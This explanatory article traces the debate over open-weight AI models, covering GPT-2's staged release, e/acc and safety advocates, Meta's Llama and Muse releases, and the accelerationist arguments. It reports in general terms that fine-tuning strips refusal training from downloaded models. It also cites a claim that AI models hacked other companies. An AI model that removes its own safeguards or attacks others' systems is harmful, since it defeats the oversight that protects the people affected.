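# Open-weight AI models in the dispute between accelerationists and AI safety advocates

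## What an open-weight release is and who argues about it

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Companies such as Meta in the United States and DeepSeek in China have released models this way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and offer access only as a service, so those models are called closed. People have argued publicly since 2019 about whether developers should publish the weights of very capable systems. The most vocal groups today are accelerationists, who want faster AI development with few restrictions, and AI safety advocates, who fear that the most capable systems could cause catastrophes and want limits on them.

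### What a person can do with the weights

A language model converts text into numbers, runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each word (or piece of a word) that might come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Developers set them through training, in which the model predicts the next word in a huge body of text and a procedure adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of predictions to make later ones more accurate. OpenAI's GPT-2, built in 2019, had 1.5 billion weights, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion. Training is the expensive part, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the result without paying for it.

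Most people never handle that file. They type into ChatGPT, or their software sends a request to the developer's servers, and only the answer comes back. This arrangement, called hosted access, lets the developer log, limit or refuse requests, block customers, and change the model without notice. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes the monitoring as both a benefit and a drawback, since the logs that expose criminals also contain other users' sensitive data.

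When people run the weights on their own hardware, their data stay with them, the model stays the same for as long as they keep the file, and no company can switch it off. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose, changing its weights and behavior. A hospital might do this to teach a model its terminology. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. A model that declines to explain how to make a weapon does so because it was trained to refuse, and further training can undo this. Any filters that the developer ran on its own servers do not come with the download. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that removing safeguards takes minimal cost and effort, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident while fine-tuning a model for something else.

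The developer also cannot take a release back, because copies spread immediately. A license can forbid certain uses, but it is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues, for example, cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the license prohibited it.

The hardware to run an open-weight model still costs money. Compressed to one byte per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 405 gigabytes of graphics memory, and an Nvidia H100 chip holds 80. Solaiman and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that running it took at least eight such chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before servers and electricity. At the model's original numerical precision, the chips came to $300,000. The figure for DeepSeek v3 was $256,000. Fully fine-tuning the Llama model took 3.25 terabytes of memory, eight times what the compressed version needs to run, though methods that train only a small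 set of added weights need far less.

Some small models run on a personal computer, but they are less capable. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that on a widely used index of benchmark scores in September 2026, the best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 below. People can also rent access to open models from a hosting company. In August 2026, eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, had open weights. Like the provider of a closed model, a host can monitor users and refuse requests, but users can switch to another host or run the model on their own hardware.

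### Open weights, open source and the range between

Journalists and companies often call such models "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses the term more strictly. Under its Open Source AI Definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data it cannot lawfully share but must still describe it fully.

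Few well-known models meet the definition of open-source AI. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a group of open-source program offices, list OLMo and Pythia among the examples that do, and Llama and Mixtral among the many commercial models that fall short. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe the definition requires. Some models are fully open, including one that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its data and training code.

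The difference matters a great deal to a scientist who wants to reproduce a model or learn why it behaves as it does. It matters much less for misuse, because repurposing a model requires the weights but not the data. This is why the safety dispute focuses on weights.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman, describes a range of options from fully closed to fully open: a developer can keep a system entirely in-house, release it in stages, let people use a hosted version, sell access through a programming interface, offer the weights for download, or publish everything. People loosely call the last two open source, as Seger and colleagues observe in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). Policy researchers call the middle options structured access when the developer uses a controlled interface to enforce rules, watch for abuse and revoke permission.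 Seger and colleagues favored staged or gated release over unrestricted release for the most capable models, according to the literature review in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

A model can move along this scale against its maker's wishes. In 2022, Stability AI first released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them twelve days after the launch.

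### OpenAI's promise and the GPT-2 quarrel

The arguments are older than the present camps. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that if humanity was going to develop AI anyway, someone other than Google should do it first, and the technology should belong to the world. The exchange appears in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. That December the two men launched OpenAI as a non-profit that would encourage its researchers to publish and would share its patents. Conn (2015) reproduced the announcement the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, with the wording that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own page (2015), the phrase now ends at "as possible".

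The journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI's founders whether making its AI open would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that many AIs in many hands would include the occasional bad actor, but that a single AI far stronger than everything else was the worse danger. Within a week, the blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). He argued that if a team that wants to test its system for years publishes its work, a careless team can switch the system on at once, so openness lets the most careless person in the world set the pace. He granted that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, but argued that it failed if capability jumped suddenly or control proved hard.

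Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, took the point seriously. In an email about the essay on January 2, 2016, he told Musk that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) disclosed the exchange after Musk sued the company.

The first public fight came on February 14, 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The model could write several coherent paragraphs on a given prompt. OpenAI declined to release the full model, its training code or its data because it feared fake news, impersonation, spam and automated abuse. It published a much smaller version, admitted that some researchers could reproduce the large one, and said the delay would give the field time to discuss norms.

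Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers mostly disliked OpenAI's decision to restrict access to GPT-2. They thought the model was nothing special and suspected a play for publicity. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, made a more careful case in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He argued that restricting access is the only defense against technologies that destroy things physically, such as nuclear weapons, but that technologies that deceive lose much of their power once the public knows about them, as happened with Photoshop. He therefore thought that making the public aware of GPT-2 would protect people better than restricting it. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He wrote that people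 tell each other nearly everything through written language, and that a machine producing endless plausible comments could fake a public consensus at almost no cost.

From May, OpenAI called its approach "staged release". Over nine months it published four increasingly large versions, with roughly 120 million, 350 million, 770 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and studied the effects after each release. In August, before OpenAI had released the largest version, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modeling rebuilt it for about $50,000 of cloud computing. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the weights online and justified this in *OpenGPT-2* by arguing that the best detectors of machine-written text were themselves models of this kind.

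When OpenAI released its own full version that November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also reported that researchers at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, and that its own detector caught about 95% of the large model's output, too few to rely on the detector alone. Zhang's readers could conclude that the fears had been overblown, and OpenAI could answer that GPT-2 was too unreliable to attract abusers but that later models would be reliable enough. GPT-2 was too weak to settle which explanation was right, and the dispute resumed with stronger models, above all Meta's Llama series from 2023.

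### Accelerationists and safety advocates

By then the accelerationists had a name. In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc (pronounced ee-ack). He was Guillaume Verdon, whom Fortune (2023) described as a former Google quantum computing engineer. He had met his co-founders, including another pseudonymous user, Bayeslord, in online audio chats where, by his account in the diyhpl.us transcript *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), they "started ripping on EAs and AI safety". "EAs" are effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good it can, and the name e/acc mocks theirs. Verdon, writing as Beff, set out the doctrine in 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He argued that nature favors whatever captures and uses more energy, that competition among many varied actors is better than top-down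 direction at finding useful things, and that top-down control breaks when the people at the top go bad. Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, lists the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of Y Combinator, among his allies.

AI safety began as a small research field championed by rationalists (an online community devoted to clear reasoning) and effective altruists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, turned to the dangers of advanced AI in 2005. The field reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, in an open letter that more than a thousand people initially signed. In May, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a Center for AI Safety statement on the "risk of extinction from AI". The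 usual safety position on weights resembles the proposal by Seger and colleagues to release most models but hold back the most capable.

Neither camp is uniform. Bayeslord has said that e/acc supports work on aligning AI with human aims but objects to fear and to "the power hungry". Verdon defends billionaires and has likened their wealth to votes, so he objects to control from above much more than to unequal power. Among safety advocates, an early post on the Future of Life Institute site described a split between people who feared that one company would build advanced AI and choose its values, and people who feared what anyone might do with a published system. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, signed the pause letter within a year of his company's release of Stable Diffusion. Some companies also have ties to both camps. Scott (2026), writing for Truthout, counted Google, Meta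 and OpenAI in the coalition behind a July 2026 letter promoting open weights, while employees and executives of the same firms signed a letter days later in favor of slowing frontier development.

### Estimates of risk and commitments to decentralization

Much of the dispute among these people is about how much harm and how much good a given release would add, and evidence can change those estimates. Zhang wanted GPT-2 released because he judged it deceptive rather than destructive, and he wrote that sufficiently dangerous destructive technologies should never be easily accessible. A model that helped someone make a pathogen would presumably change his answer. Alexander named the facts that would change his own answer.

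Other people hold as a principle that no company or government should decide who may use AI. Verdon derives his preference for competition over central control from a theory of evolution and physics, so a study of one model's misuse would not refute it. Critics have noticed this kind of commitment since at least 2019, when Zelikman wrote of an "almost-universal perception that access to AI is an inherent good". In 2025, Özcan and colleagues complained that people often treat openness "as a goal in itself". Such a commitment is not a mistake in reasoning, because a person can accept some added crime in exchange for a freedom. Programmers who fought American export controls on encryption, for example, were defending a right to publish.

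In practice, people mix predictions with values, and one can sound like the other. Musk said in 2015 that the best defense against misuse of AI was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", in a statement reprinted in The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*. This is a prediction that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and it could turn out false, though it sounds like a statement of principle. Safety advocates also have fixed values. Alexander thought that a company using AI to dominate the world would not be bad on the same scale as human extinction, and someone who agrees may oppose a release even after the evidence has made extinction look very unlikely.

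## How Meta's Llama releases divided the two camps

Between 2023 and 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released four generations of a language model called Llama, all available to download. The releases shifted the dispute from one research model to a company's policy. Safety advocates came to treat Meta as the leading example of what they opposed, while supporters of open AI gained an ally with far more money than any university or volunteer group.

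### A research release that lasted about a week

Meta announced the first Llama model on February 24, 2023, in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). It came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and was meant for researchers who lacked the computers to train such systems themselves. The license forbade commercial use. Academics, officials, civil society groups and industry laboratories had to apply for access, and Meta decided each case individually to "prevent misuse".

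Meta sent the weights to everyone it approved, so a single recipient could defeat the approval process by leaking them. In early March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and people began sharing the weights over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central server from which Meta could have them removed.

On June 6, two senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the leak (U.S. Senate, 2023). Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led a Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology. They accepted that outsiders can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect, and that closed development could entrench the largest firms. But they thought that developers could respond to abuse of a hosted model and could do nothing about abuse of a published one. They also accused Meta of failing to foresee an obvious leak and of publishing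 almost nothing about how it had assessed the risk.

The senators' main example was a request to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money. ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. The comparison was a little unfair because LLaMA was a base model, trained to continue text but not in how to handle requests. Among other things, the senators asked Meta whether it had any policy for deciding that a model was too capable to publish, a question Zuckerberg answered in different ways over the next three years.

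Defenders of open release saw the senators' letter as a threat. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at a free-market think tank, called it a "nasty gram" and an example of the "politics of intimidation", as quoted in the R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. On the day the senators wrote, Marc Andreessen, a Meta board member, published *Why AI Will Save the World*, in which he opposed all regulatory barriers to open-source AI. Zuckerberg declined to comment, but Meta restated its commitment to open science. Later that month, VentureBeat reported that the company was preparing a version of LLaMA for commercial use despite the inquiry.

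### Llama 2 and the protest in San Francisco

Llama 2 came out on July 18, 2023, with up to 70 billion parameters. This time Meta barely restricted access. Businesses could use the model for free unless they had more than 700 million monthly users, in which case they needed Meta's permission. Meta published both a chat version trained to refuse harmful requests and a base version without that training.

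Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, responded by calling a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office for September 29. In Elmore (2023), *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, she demanded that Meta stop publishing weights, take AI risks seriously, and take responsibility for the harm its models cause. The phrase "irreversible proliferation" borrows from the language of nuclear weapons. insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023) carried her press statement, in which she objected to "a Wild West where my good AI fights your bad AI" and asked for regulation like that for medicines and airplanes, where a product must be safe before anyone sells it. Peter Park, an MIT researcher who supported the protest, predicted that Llama 2 and its successors would probably let criminals and hostile states run fraud and propaganda campaigns "with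 unprecedented ease".

Some of the sharpest criticism came from Elmore's own side. Richard Ngo, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, replied under her post that existing models were nowhere near as dangerous as the systems most safety researchers worried about. He expected the Llama models already released to do more good than harm "by a significant margin". He wanted her to base her case against publishing weights on what future models might do. Otherwise, he warned, safety advocates would enter the debates that mattered, five or ten years later, with a record of failed predictions. Elmore answered that the models were already unsafe and that later ones would be worse.

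Matthew Barnett, who was mildly opposed to trying to halt AI development, planned to attend the protest anyway. He thought that Llama was not dangerous yet, but that continued releases would eventually help terrorists, and that a single biological attack would probably cancel all the good that Meta's openness had done. Another commenter thought Elmore had picked the wrong company, since Meta lagged behind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which talked about safety while racing ahead. Elmore had also complained that Llama was not truly open source, because Meta's license restricted its use, but she dropped the point after readers objected that it confused people.

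Press reports presented the protesters' opponents more as people who build and study open models than as self-declared accelerationists. beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI* reproduces an account from the magazine IEEE Spectrum, which described the other side as those who think that only an open approach can make AI trustworthy. This group was broader than e/acc and included many academics who wanted to examine the models and had no wish to speed up AI development. Accelerationists benefited greatly from these allies, because scientific access is easier to defend in a newspaper than speed.

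### LeCun against Hinton and Bengio

The most prominent of those academics was Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for the research behind modern AI. In 2023 the three disagreed publicly about AI's dangers. Hinton left Google in May so that he could speak about them, and he and Bengio signed the statement on the risk of extinction. LeCun thought that language models were nowhere near human intelligence and that fear of losing control of them was premature. According to insideHPC, Elmore's statement described LeCun as unworried about bad actors gaining access to powerful AI, even AI with human-level abilities, because better-resourced people with good intentions would have AI too.

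In late October, he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would suit themselves. Writing on X to the physicist Max Tegmark, he added that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were helping them make the case for a ban on open research. If the campaign succeeded, he wrote, a small number of companies would control AI, which he called a catastrophe. Two days later he signed an open letter, organized by Mozilla, that called openness "an antidote, not a poison" for AI safety.

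Hinton replied that LeCun could call the risk of an AI takeover tiny only by giving great weight to his own opinion and almost none to that of many equally qualified experts. He later compared publishing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American chain of electronics shops. Few criminal groups can afford to train a large model, he argued, but many could afford to fine-tune a published one. Bengio had supported open-source software for most of his career and still did for most systems. He made an exception for the most capable ones, and argued that the decision to publish those should not belong to the chief executive of the company that made them.

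Hinton's Radio Shack comparison is an argument against LeCun's prediction that good actors would outmatch bad ones, but not against LeCun's conviction that control of AI by a few firms would itself be a catastrophe.

### Zuckerberg's case for openness, and its conditions

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and its largest version, Llama 3.1 405B, on July 23. Zuckerberg published an essay the same day, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. His main comparison was with Unix. He expected open AI models to overtake closed ones, as the open-source Linux had overtaken the competing closed versions of Unix that computer companies sold. He argued that open models gave developers control over their own data, freedom from a supplier who could change the terms, and lower costs. Meta also changed its license to let people use Llama's output to train other models, which it had previously forbidden.

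Zuckerberg was frank about what Meta stood to gain. TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'* quotes him insisting that Meta must never depend on a competitor's closed system that could "restrict what we build". He was thinking of Apple, whose control of the iPhone had long limited what Meta could do with its apps. He added that Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little. The company had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its data center designs, because other firms adopted and improved them. He also expected competition to stay so close that releasing any one model would not give away much of an advantage. The technology writer M.G. Siegler thought this was a good argument at that point in the race, and noted that the race would eventually slow down.

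Zuckerberg distinguished accidents from deliberate misuse. He expected fewer accidents with open models because more people could examine them. On misuse, he thought that if everyone had models of about the same generation, governments and large institutions would prevail over small groups because of their greater computing power. He proposed judging a model by whether it helped someone do harm more than a quick web search would. TIME contrasted this with the view of many safety researchers that open models had already contributed to harms such as deepfakes, and that far worse could follow.

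Zuckerberg also argued that closing American models would deny them to American startups and universities but not to China, because China's spies were skilled and a stolen model would fit on a thumb drive. Hasnain, a blogger, quoted the passage in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* and responded first with "yikes" and then with "this makes sense".

In April 2024 Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would hold a model back if its abilities changed qualitatively and release no longer seemed responsible. Fortune (2025) later described this as leaving himself "some wiggle room". In February 2025 Meta made the condition more specific in a written policy, its Frontier AI Framework. If a model significantly helped someone carry out a catastrophic attack, Meta would keep it in-house until the company had reduced the risk. Meta would stop developing a model that made possible an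 attack nobody could otherwise mount. The senators had asked for such a policy in 2023, but Meta itself wrote the rules, ran the tests and decided whether a model had passed.

### Llama in two armies

On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. They had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta, whose terms prohibited military use, told Reuters that the use was unauthorized and that a single outdated American model hardly mattered next to China's own spending on AI. Its head of AI research doubted that so little data could have achieved much.

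Both of Meta's points about ChatBIT were reasonable, and neither answered the complaint that the license had no force.

Three days later Meta opened Llama to American defense and intelligence agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, making an exception to its ban on military use. Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, read this as both a military move and a political defense of open models. If Llama helped the Pentagon, politicians would find it harder to call it a gift to China. The exception also made the restriction on military use depend on the user's nationality, which a downloadable file cannot check.

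### Llama 4, the closed Muse Spark and the return to open weights

Meta released two Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which it then held back. The reception was poor. Testers found that the version Meta had used to score well on a popular chatbot ranking differed from the one people could download. A critical blog post, *Zuckerberg Ate His Own Open-Source Manifesto* (2026), describes the episode as the moment Meta's policy broke down, and recounts that LeCun later conceded problems with the published results. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company.

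By then Zuckerberg had hired an expensive new team, Meta Superintelligence Labs. On July 30, 2025, he published a letter about "superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. He wrote that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta released the team's first large model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without downloadable weights. Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* reported that Meta would let only selected partners try it through a programming interface.

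Four months later Meta changed direction again. On August 10, 2026, it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a personal computer with one graphics chip, under a license that allows almost any use (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). On October 15 it released Muse Spark Open, under a license that limits commercial use. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion of them at a time, and can run on two Apple desktop computers together. Meta gave the open version extra safety training and said that it met the company's thresholds for release, although the full evaluation report would come later.

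| Release | Date | Access |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Weights for approved researchers, then leaked |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Weights for nearly everyone |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 | April and July 2024 | Weights for nearly everyone |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Weights for two models, the largest held back |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Weights, permissive license |
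| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Weights, limited commercial license |

Accounts differ on whether Meta closed Muse Spark for safety or commercial reasons. Zuckerberg's letter of July 2025 suggested a concern for safety, but a Bloomberg article republished by Jewish World Review described a company that wanted proprietary models it could charge for. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, saw the return to openness as an attempt to regain momentum after Meta's models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. The order of events fits the commercial explanation better. Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which is newer than the model Meta kept closed in April, and a company worried mainly about capability would have been more reluctant to release the newer model.

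Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, the essay that accompanied Glimmer, is Zuckerberg's fullest statement of why he prefers openness. His 2024 argument relied mainly on Linux and the cost of software, but here he argued that safety comes from a balance of power, in which people and institutions with competing AI systems keep each other in check. If one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he wrote, that person could win in court while being in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He thought the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to build powerful models and keep them for themselves. He told Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks other people discussed.

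His conditions for release changed too. Meta's board would now approve the safety criteria for each release and review whether the model met them, so he was no longer the only judge. He wrote that few precedents exist on biological and chemical weapons, and that Meta and others should adjust their strategy if harmful cases begin to appear. That rule is sensible for a hosted service but suits open weights badly, because Meta could not recall the model that caused the harm.

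Chan and Ortutay (2026) collected the replies to Zuckerberg's essay in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg about open models but thought that only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's. Platformer objected that Zuckerberg had redefined safety as a question of who holds the power, when the urgent question was whether anyone could control the systems.

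### Which predictions about Llama came true

The safety advocates were right about what happens after a model is released. Meta's limits on access to the first LLaMA failed almost at once, and the company could not withdraw a model from users it disapproved of, as ChatBIT showed. The senators could also easily imagine criminals adopting LLaMA, and the security company CrowdStrike has since reported that criminals were probably using Llama-based models.

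Park's stronger claim, that Llama would make fraud and propaganda easier than ever, cannot be checked, because nobody has measured how much would have happened without Llama. Scammers also had ChatGPT, and the senators' letter listed cases of people using it for malware, phishing and financial fraud. Barnett's forecast of a terrorist attack had no date, so it cannot yet be proven wrong. Ngo has the best record of the people who argued under Elmore's post. Llama 2 did not cause harm on the scale that safety researchers feared, and his advice to object to the policy instead of the current model looks sound in hindsight.

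Zuckerberg's most specific prediction, made in July 2024, was that Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry starting the following year, but Llama 4 was not close. Although open models spread widely, as his comparison with Linux had suggested, Chinese models took the place he had planned for Llama. Researchers at Stanford found that by September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were built on Chinese models. In 2024 he had presented openness as an American advantage over China. Two years later, in Meta's August essay, he wrote that foreign laboratories held several advantages in open models and asked Washington to loosen the rules on training data.

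The Llama releases don't provide a test of the claim that China would steal closed models anyway, because Meta had already released Llama's weights. They also don't test LeCun's belief that good people with strong AI will defeat bad people with strong AI, because neither group relied on Llama as its best model. LeCun also warned that a ban on open research would leave a few companies in control of AI. There was no such ban, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still own the strongest models.

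## The accelerationist case for open release

Zuckerberg argued for publishing Llama partly because it suited Meta. Others have argued that any developer should be free to publish any model. The best-known versions of this argument come from Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist on Meta's board; Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI systems; and Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc. Howard is a poor fit for the accelerationist label because he favors regulating risky uses of AI, but he made the case most carefully.

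Accelerationists make two independent arguments for open release, often in the same paragraph. The defense argument is that people protect themselves better when everyone has good models. The monopoly argument is that keeping models from the public would give a few companies or governments a dangerous amount of power.

### The defense argument

Andreessen told the Stratechery podcast that he wrote his June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). The essay went through five fears about AI and dismissed four of them: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs or cause crippling inequality. He accepted the fifth, writing that "AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things". He thought a ban was hopeless,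 because anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and published code, whereas plutonium is hard to come by. He argued that most of the harmful uses are already crimes, and he wanted the people whose job is to prevent them to use AI too, in cyberdefense, biological defense and the hunt for terrorists. To counter fake videos, he proposed cryptographic signatures that let people prove which recordings are real.

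A month later Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, asked what would happen if the most powerful models were open to everyone. Some people would use them to hurt others, he wrote, but "most people are not Bad Guys". The world's leading academics in computer security, biological weapons and social engineering could also use the full models to study threats, and share their work. He thought this would be safer than leaving the job to a handful of people at a for-profit company.

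Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. Criminals and hostile states will get powerful models whatever the law says, by theft, bribery or training their own.
2. Most people who have a model will use it to create and protect, so defenders outnumber attackers.
3. A model that can find a weakness for an attacker can find the same weakness for a defender.
4. Many users with varied expertise find flaws faster than one company can.
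5. Software security has already worked this way. Its experts learned that keeping a system's workings secret protects it badly.

The conclusion is that a society in which everyone has the models is safer than one in which only a few do.

Howard defended the claim that attackers and defenders draw on the same knowledge. He argued that an AI would have to identify a piece of infrastructure before it could help someone turn it into a weapon, since "if AI can't identify it, then it can't use it". Defenders with the same AI could therefore identify the same infrastructure and start protecting it. He admitted that protecting infrastructure is harder than identifying it. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, for example, someone would have to secure every such printer, which he called a big job, though a smaller and less invasive one than restricting the world's computers.

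Howard was right to compare the jobs of attackers and defenders, but his comparison leaves out time. An attacker needs only one unprotected printer, while defenders have to reach all of them first, so outnumbering attackers helps only if defenders can act on what they find. In software they often can, because a company can send a fix to millions of machines within days. Nobody can do that for laboratory equipment, let alone for human immune systems. The software precedent therefore supports the defense argument much better for hacking than for biology.

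Openness works in software security because reporting a flaw leads to its repair. For open-weight models, this is true mainly of flaws that outsiders find in other software by using the model, since the makers of that software can fix them. Outsiders may also find faults in the model itself, such as a way around its safeguards, but the developer cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded.

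Howard also argued for many models rather than a few by citing the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who warned that a monoculture may worsen security risks. If most services rely on the same two or three closed systems, one weakness affects all of them at once.

The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, in notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, asked who would build the defenses. Governments usually handle biological defense and cyberdefense, and Jacobs doubted that a man who resisted nearly all government regulation of AI had thought about what he was asking governments to do. Andreessen's closing plan does have governments working "in partnership with the private sector" on each area of risk. The defense argument therefore depends on public programs, which publishing a model does not create.

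### The monopoly argument

Andreessen built his version of the case on a theory that economists use to explain the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. "Baptists" campaigned for the ban because they sincerely believed alcohol was destroying society. "Bootleggers" made fortunes selling illegal alcohol once it passed. In AI, he thought, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear catastrophe, and the Bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from rules that keep competitors out. "The problem with the Bootleggers is that they win", he wrote. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks then grew much larger.

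Howard's target was a white paper called *Frontier AI Regulation*, many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI and Google. It proposed safety standards for the most capable models, with a regulator to enforce them and possibly a license to develop or deploy such models at all. He began his essay as a critical review of the paper. The two men's reasoning together runs as follows:

1. People exaggerate the dangers of AI, some sincerely and some because they stand to gain.
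2. Governments respond by requiring a license to develop powerful models.
3. Licensing shuts out startups and open-source developers and leaves a cartel of approved companies.
4. The few people with full access to the strongest models gain a growing advantage over everyone else.
5. Such a cartel, or the government behind it, is a greater danger than the misuse of open models.

Howard argued that safety rules would end in restricted access even if regulators meant well. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, he reasoned, and nobody can guarantee that its owner will never do harm with it. A regulator who demands that guarantee has to keep the model itself from people and let them use only a narrow, supervised service. Insiders can still fine-tune the full model, study its internal workings and use it to build a better one, so everyone who wants power tries to become an insider.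 Some would spend the $100 million or so that Howard thought it took to train a leading model, some would steal one, and others would seek jobs at the companies or in the government offices that decide who gets a license. He expected the winners to include organized crime as well as big companies and governments, and he feared that only violence could undo the imbalance.

He also thought the rules could not work without extreme surveillance. He wrote that gamers own more computing power than AI developers, and that volunteers could link their machines over the internet to train a model together. A government would have to monitor personal computers to stop them. Andreessen made the same point by imagining a world government using black helicopters to seize graphics chips.

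If models leak as easily as Howard and Andreessen believed, a cartel could not keep them to itself for long, which is awkward for both accounts. Howard implies an answer in his list of winners. Licensing would bind people who obey the law, so a student or a small company would lose access while a gang could still buy stolen weights. That is a good objection to licensing, but it describes a world with many powerful groups, some of them criminal, and not quite the single center of control he warned of elsewhere.

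Andreessen's claim that people exaggerate AI's risks is his weakest premise. He supported it mostly by questioning motives, calling professional AI safety researchers "paid to be doomers" and the movement a cult. But people can be paid to say something true, as he conceded when he wrote that self-interested "Bootleggers" exploit sincere "Baptists" even when the Baptists are right. Jacobs pointed out that Andreessen has a financial motive too, since his firm invests in AI companies and he grows richer as they succeed.

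Howard's argument did not depend on the fears about AI being exaggerated. If AI's progress stalled, he thought, the proposed rules would be unnecessary and might hand a few companies a fairly valuable market, but he wrote that "we can live with it". He was concerned about the case in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. The fears would then be justified, he thought, and licensing would put that technology in very few hands. He had already written *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) with the philosopher Seth Lazar and Narayanan, and in its subtitle they attributed the greatest risks of technology to "the people who control it".

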